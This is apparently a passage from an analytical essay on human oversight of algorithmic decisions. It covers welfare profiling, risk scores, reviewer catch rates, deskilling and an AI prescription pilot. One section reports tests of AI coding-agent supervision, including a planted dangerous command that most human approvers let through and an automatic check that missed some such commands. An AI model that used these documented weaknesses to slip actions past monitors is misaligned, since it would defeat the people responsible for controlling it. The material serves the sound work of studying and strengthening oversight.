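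He concludes that if officials and the public believe a reviewer will catch the errors, they may accept an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable. Requiring human review then makes a flawed system look legitimate. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because judges could disagree with it. The court did not require evidence that judges could tell when the score was wrong.

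Green also argues that review requirements shift blame. When an output harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who had the final say, even if she had little chance of noticing the error. Something similar happened after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. But Uber had also given her a job that people do badly, which was to watch a car that usually drove itself.

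Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review both, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

### Replies to Green

Some reviewers catch errors. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline screeners overrode many of the faulty scores that a software error produced. About a tenth of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the algorithm. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* adds that drivers have rescued autonomous cars from danger and that many ChatGPT users notice its factual mistakes. But the article reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.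 It concludes that the law should require tests of human oversight, which is close to part of Green's proposal.

These successes show that review can work in some settings, so the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong. They weaken Green's argument about policy less, because a law that requires review in every agency can't assume that every reviewer will have the kind of extra information the screeners had.

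Green's standard may also be too demanding, because even an unreliable reviewer can be worth having. Suppose a benefits algorithm is wrong in 20% of cases, and a reviewer catches only 30% of its errors while spoiling 2% of its correct outputs. Of 1,000 decisions, she corrects 60 and spoils 16, so 44 more people get the right decision. Most errors still get past her, so a politician who told the public that she would catch them would be misleading it. An agency can know that a reviewer improves results only if it has measured both rates, which again supports Green's demand for evidence.

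Human review can have purposes other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, considers accountability and empathy as well as bias. Someone who loses her benefits may want to explain her situation to a person who can respond. Her explanation might also tell the reviewer things only she knows. Reviewing a decision after a complaint may work better than approving a long queue of outputs, because the person complaining points to what might be wrong. We can't learn much about this kind of review from the experiments on routine acceptance.

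The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, since nobody knows which algorithms governments would have rejected without a promise of human review. The Wisconsin ruling supports Green, but Oregon dropped its child-welfare tool even though human screeners made the decisions, so human review doesn't always protect a system from criticism. Green's alternative, public approval before adoption, would probably not have prevented Allegheny's software fault, which somebody still had to notice once the tool was in use.

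### Professionals and a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

The applicants they judged were real people, drawn from 528 members of the public who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, a proxy for performance at work, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, a proxy for repaying a loan, they received money, saw it triple, and decided how much to return to the lender.

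The team then trained AI models to predict these results. The "generic" models used each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered measured accuracy from about 92% to 85%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had no separate data for testing the models.

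Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 people to decide alone, 474 to see the fair AI's grades and 477 to see the generic AI's. They told people which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done at the sums or how much money that applicant had returned.

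The professionals hardly followed either AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most users of each AI would have earned significantly more by always following it, and as a group they earned no more than people who had no AI. Both systems therefore worked on the outcome that determined the professionals' pay, but the professionals mostly overrode them.

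The AI nevertheless influenced whom the professionals chose. Those without AI tended to favour women and Germans. Those with the fair AI still tended to favour Germans, but no longer women. Those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

The reviewers' own preferences mattered as well. Before the task, the researchers asked each reviewer what kind of applicant they favoured. Those who said they preferred men chose more men, those who preferred Germans chose more Germans, and this link was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. So the generic AI's bias was added to the reviewers' own, which the fair AI did not remove. The researchers had worried that even a fair AI might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this.

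The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's own research unit, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and Gaudeul and colleagues likewise describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion. The EU Policy Lab (2025) later wrote that overseers were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was programmed for fairness, which could be misread as automation bias.

In the experiment, oversight did not eliminate discrimination, but it may have reduced it. Gaudeul and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who had none, and did not report how much discrimination the generic AI would have produced if it had made every choice. The professionals ignored most of the generic AI's advice, including the useful part, so they probably weakened the effect of its strong preference for men.

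The payments also gave people no reason to correct the bias, since the researchers warned about discrimination but rewarded performance, much as an employer might. In follow-up interviews about how they would act at work, 13 of the professionals said they saw it as their role to represent their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer advice on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right.

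### Near-total acceptance in Poland and Spain

Official statistics from two countries show the opposite pattern, with staff accepting nearly all automated decisions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A caseworker interviewed each person, the system scored each answer from 0 to 8, and the total determined the profile, according to GISWatch. HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile were excluded from most programmes and had no right of appeal, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

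Officially, the algorithm's profiles were only advice, and caseworkers could change them. The research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The government abandoned the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that it violated data-protection standards (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*).

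In Spain, police use VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer answers questions, the system calculates a risk level, and the officer can raise it. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, audited the system and reported in 2022 that officers kept the calculated level in 95% of cases.

The rate at which reviewers accept a system's outputs limits how many of its errors they can have caught. If they override a share *o* of all outputs and the system is wrong in a share *e*, they catch at most *o/e* of the errors, because each override corrects at most one error.

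| Outputs overridden | System's error rate | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 25% |

The true catch rate could be much lower, since some overrides may have been mistakes. For a yes/no decision, people who override 1% of outputs can't raise or lower accuracy by more than one percentage point. So if reviewers accept nearly every output, their review can't have made a bad system much more accurate. They may still have been careful, since the system may have been excellent.

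Nobody can give an error rate for the Polish algorithm, partly because it is unclear what a correct profile would have been. The profile determined what help a person could get, so it wasn't simply a forecast that later events could confirm. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that caseworkers were critical of the algorithm, so they are unlikely to have accepted its results because they thought them excellent.

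Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that caseworkers also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it, so some of their resistance never appeared in the statistics. For example, a caseworker might steer someone towards a different answer before the system calculated the score. She would then have changed the result but be recorded as having accepted it. Virginia's pretrial officers did the same when they adjusted a defendant's answers.

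Automation bias is therefore only one possible explanation for Poland's figures. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also examine electronic surveillance of staff, working conditions and how managers interpreted the policy. *How Context Matters*, a related study of the same system, argues that research has focused too much on the limits of human thinking and neglected the policy, organisation, profession and technology around the reviewer. HIIG reports that the rules themselves made a profile difficult to change. Staff may also have thought overriding was pointless. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13 of every 100 registered unemployed people got a place on the kind of programme that the profiles controlled access to. If places stayed that scarce, people given a better profile would often still have received no help.

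The Spanish figure is also hard to interpret, in this case because the worst errors are rare. These are cases in which VioGén calculates a low risk and the man then kills the woman. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, in a review of 98 killings, the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Killings are so rare among the many thousands of cases assessed that officers could in principle have raised the risk level for all 55 women and still accepted 95% of the system's results. The acceptance rate alone can't show whether officers missed warning signs that a careful officer would have seen.

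A low acceptance rate does not guarantee good oversight either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment departed from the AI's recommendations far more often than Polish caseworkers did, but they neither earned more nor prevented discrimination.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time to form their own opinion. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School (2025), where he teaches. An agency that decides 10,000 cases a year can review them all in about 330 hours if each takes two minutes. At half an hour each, it needs 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time employees. An agency that adopted the algorithm to save on staff may be reluctant to hire them. Its budget is a good indication of which kind of review it intends.

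Extra time won't help much if the reviewer has only the information the system has already used. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals saw the same six characteristics as the generic AI and could not ask applicants anything. In interviews, the professionals said they could add most by judging a candidate's particular situation. The Allegheny screeners had the opportunity to judge particular situations. Reviewers also need to learn what happened afterwards, or they can't tell which of their reasons for overriding were good.

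Competence means more than experience in the job. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the EU's data-protection supervisor, lists expertise as a condition for effective oversight. But the hiring and lending professionals already had relevant jobs, and 55% of them often used decision-support systems. They said they did not know when to override. A bank could, for instance, tell its officers that its model performs poorly for people who have recently moved to the country. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act may make such training less common, because it replaces a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

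Reviewers have to be able to overrule a system in practice as well as on paper. Polish caseworkers could formally change a profile, but the rules made this difficult. Virginia's 15% limit on pretrial officers' overrides has a similar effect. If a model begins to fail in 30% of cases, an officer who obeys that limit can correct at most half of its errors. Someone also needs the power to suspend the system, because correcting the same fault one case at a time does not fix its cause.

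Protection from blame is the hardest condition to meet. An officer who wrongly raises a woman's risk level has used up police time, while one who accepts a low level can say that the system calculated it. An organisation can reduce this imbalance by judging both choices on what the reviewer knew at the time, and by asking for reasons for accepting a doubtful output as well as for overriding one. But it can't promise never to question an override, because some professionals in the experiment used their discretion to favour applicants of their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing overrides for bias. If managers also use that review to punish honest mistakes, staff will learn to accept whatever the system produces. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously assess whether human control works, since ineffective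 oversight can leave people worse off than before.

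## Measuring oversight and keeping the ability to intervene

Organisations can easily count how often a reviewer overrides a system, but the count doesn't show whether her overrides help. In the arithmetic of overriding, the better reviewer corrected 60 of the 100 errors in 1,000 cases but made 45 correct outputs wrong, which raised accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. A reviewer who overrode 105 cases at random would correct only 10 or 11 errors on average, and accuracy would fall to about 81.6%. Both override 10.5% of cases, so a cap like Virginia's 15% would allow both.

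### Checking the reviewer

The outcomes of the overridden cases would show which of these reviewers is better, since 57% of the better reviewer's overrides were right, compared with about 10% of the other's. Some decisions have no outcome to check, however, such as an officer's refusal of a loan. The outcomes of overridden cases also don't reveal the errors that a reviewer accepted. The better reviewer accepted 895 outputs, including 40 errors, and the organisation would have to recheck a random sample of those outputs to estimate how many errors she missed. Checking 100 would turn up four or five.

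Logged reasons help explain the results if reviewers record them before anyone knows the outcome. A bank might find that overrides citing a document the model never saw were right 80% of the time, while those citing "general concern" were right 30%. It could then ask officers with only a general concern to find evidence before they override. A form that accepts a two-word reason, such as Kentucky's "flight risk", doesn't capture enough detail for this.

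An organisation can also measure the catch rate directly, by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewer overrides. If she catches 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 14 percentage points. Her true catch rate could plausibly be between 46% and 74%. When a system errs in 10% of cases, a reviewer who spoils 5% of its correct outputs has to catch more than 45% of its errors to correct more outputs than she spoils. So 50 planted errors are only just enough to show that she helps, and halving the margin would take 200. The auditors also need cases where they know the system was right, to measure her false overrides.

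Planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, because a reviewer who spots a missing signature may still overlook a misread bank statement. Planting errors also makes the measured catch rate higher than it would be on an ordinary day, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones. If a queue of 1,000 items holds ten real errors, adding 50 makes errors almost six times as common. Spreading the planted errors over several months reduces this problem. Somebody also has to remove each planted error before it affects a customer.

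The AI company Anthropic ran a test like this on Claude Code, a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs code. In the test, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the agent's actions during coding tasks. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one of the agent's requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

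An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught six of those. Adding the testers' check to the automatic one would therefore have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic gives no false-override rate for either the testers or the automatic check in this experiment. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results show how testers did on average but can't identify the good ones.

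### What the next model learns from overrides

An organisation may later retrain its system on past decisions, including those that reviewers changed. A correct override then gives the new model the right answer to a case that the old one got wrong, but an error that a reviewer accepted enters the training data as a correct answer.

The same problem arises if the organisation uses final decisions to grade the system. The system then counts as wrong only where somebody overrode it, so its measured accuracy is one minus the override rate. It would score 89.5% with either of the two reviewers above, close to its true 90%, but 100% with a reviewer who accepted everything.

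A new model trained on past overrides can learn the wrong lesson even when the overrides were correct. For example, the officer approved the shopkeeper because his debts had grown from rebuilding his house. If the data include the debts and the approval but not that reason, the model may learn that growing debts are harmless.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) formally describes this kind of retraining. Developers first train a model on examples that people have labelled. In each later round, they add *m* new examples with human labels and *k* with the current model's labels, then train again. The paper finds that retraining can make a model more accurate but also more biased, so tracking accuracy alone can miss the growing bias. In a review queue, the model in effect labels any output that people accept without looking. If a reviewer examines only 50 of 1,000 outputs, *m* is 50 and *k* is 950,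 even if all 1,000 are officially recorded as approved by a person.

A system can also distort its future training data by choosing what people see. *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (2016) argues that when people label only what an algorithm has selected for them, retraining may magnify the resulting bias. Engineers at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, had this problem with a model that ranked related images. According to *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017), they retrained it on users' latest activity and could not beat the version already in use. The new data covered only images that the old model had ranked highly. They then began showing a random selection of images in a small percentage of cases. Users saw worse results in those cases, but models trained on this much smaller set of data did better.

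A bank or hospital could similarly send a few randomly chosen cases to a reviewer who can't see the system's output. Her decisions won't always be right, but they won't copy the system's mistakes.

### Do people lose the skill?

Working without the system's output also gives reviewers practice, which they may need. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly tested whether doctors get worse at working unaided after they start using AI. That study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The AI points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel.

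The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. They measured how often the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so the drop may have other causes. Patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, although a drop remained after statistical adjustment. Three months is also short enough for seasonal changes to matter, and all four centres were in one country.

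A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres.

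| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. The less experienced doctors were gaining ordinary practice during the trial, which could have hidden a decline. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

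The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Allowing for chance, the experienced Norwegian endoscopists' detection rate could have fallen to about 23%, while the drop in the Polish study could have been less than 2 percentage points. Together, the studies leave it uncertain whether using AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it.

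### When nobody can take over

Loss of skill can be much more severe than a few missed polyps. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes accountants at a Finnish company who could no longer do part of their job without software. The software calculated how assets such as buildings and machinery lost value, for both company accounts and tax, and produced the tax reports. It was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking its reports, although they were legally responsible for them. One said, "there was no danger, because [it] worked."

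In 2015, after seven years, managers dropped the software because they wanted one standard system for the whole company. The accountants then had to do these calculations largely by hand. They had struggled to say which features they needed in the new system, because they didn't know everything the old one did. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the case, describes a required adjustment that nobody had made for two years. The company discovered the omission when its balance sheets didn't match.

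The one accountant specifically responsible for maintaining this expertise had left soon after the decision. The company had to hire consultants from the old software's maker to correct the errors. Its own staff relearned the work by studying tax rules, going through old records and working out how the software had reached its figures. Managers also made training compulsory, where before they had only encouraged it. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

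This evidence comes from one company, and only three people in the earlier report had used both systems. The researchers inferred the loss of skill from interviews, since nobody had tested the accountants beforehand. One of the three had never done the task by hand, so she had never learned the skill in the first place. In an organisation that hires people after automating a task, many staff may be in her position.

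The accountants' company could have kept its old software, which worked, but an organisation whose system is failing may not have a good option. Suppose its staff used to get 85% of cases right, and it adopted a system that got 90% right. Years later the system has slipped to 80%, but staff who have stopped practising would now manage only 70%. The system does worse than the staff once did, yet withdrawing it would lower accuracy by another 10 points. The organisation might also be slow to notice the decline, because the people who check the system have lost the skill themselves. Washington's Metro did have a fallback in 2009, because its trains still carried operators.

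Having staff practise without the system often adds only a few errors. If staff who are right 85% of the time handle 5% of cases without a system that is right 90% of the time, the result is two or three extra errors in every 1,000 cases. In return, the organisation learns how good its fallback is and can use the staff's independent decisions for retraining. The endoscopy and accounting studies didn't test how much practice is enough.

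### Supervising coding agents

People who use AI agents often supervise them differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, which at the time asked permission for each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

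Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent, intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same data, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

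Part of the increase probably comes from the change in settings. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt it. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Only 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same percentages apply to experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

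Neither auto-approval nor interruption rates show how many errors people catch. However, in the planted-command test, people asked to approve each step caught only about one dangerous command in seven, and one in 20 late in a session. Giving up those approvals therefore loses little protection. Users also seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual steps. Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. In some of those cases, users may have changed their minds rather than found a mistake in the plan.

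So fewer approvals doesn't necessarily mean much weaker oversight, and users may be putting their attention where it is more useful. Anthropic could test this by planting errors in sessions without approvals and counting how many users interrupt in time. Such a test matters most for complex work, where people seem to be less involved. Among customers who build their own agents on its models, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

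In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automatic check the default in Claude Code. The tool returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users who rarely see approval requests have more reason to read each one. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

### Loosening and tightening review

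A medical pilot in Utah reduces human review in three stages. In October 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue first prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. Beyond that, doctors check a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah added two other AI pilots at about the same time, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy.

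Approving prescriptions in advance can prevent a bad one, which later review can only discover. Relying on later review is easier to accept for an acne cream than for an opioid.

The number of patients alone is weak evidence that an AI is ready for less review. If doctors find no serious errors in *n* prescriptions, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. These limits assume that the doctors catch every error. If they catch only 60%, the limit after 100 patients is about 5%. Acne treatments also take weeks to work, so 100 patients could sign up before anyone knows whether the first ones got better.

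Before reducing doctors' review of an AI's treatment choices, a regulator should want evidence that the AI's error rate is below a limit set in advance. That rate should be measured against the decisions of doctors who chose a treatment without seeing the AI's choice. The regulator should also want to know how patients fared after the treatment had time to work, and how many errors planted to test the reviewing doctors were caught.

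Weekly samples can show when to tighten review again. Suppose doctors check 20 prescriptions a week, and the AI's error rate rises from 1% to 5%. A rule that restores full review after three errors in four weeks would detect the rise within the first four weeks about 77% of the time. If the rate stayed at 1%, the rule would cause a false alarm in about 5% of four-week periods.

Some events should prompt tighter review before the sample shows a problem. A new version of the model has no record of its own, and a change in the patients can make the old record irrelevant, as happened with Michigan's sepsis alert during the pandemic. A single error may also justify tighter review if it reveals a fault that will recur, such as failing to read a patient's list of allergies. Tightening review should generally require less evidence than loosening it, because too little review can harm patients, while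 unnecessary review wastes doctors' time.

The conditions for going back should be in the plan from the start. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a company's pilot runs for 12 months from launch, and the company is responsible for monitoring it. The company and both state agencies involved must sign any amendment to the safety protocol, so the company can't loosen the protocol on its own, but it can block an amendment to tighten it.

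A service that has grown to 10,000 patients while doctors checked 20 prescriptions a week can't return to having them approve every prescription unless it has also kept enough doctors available.
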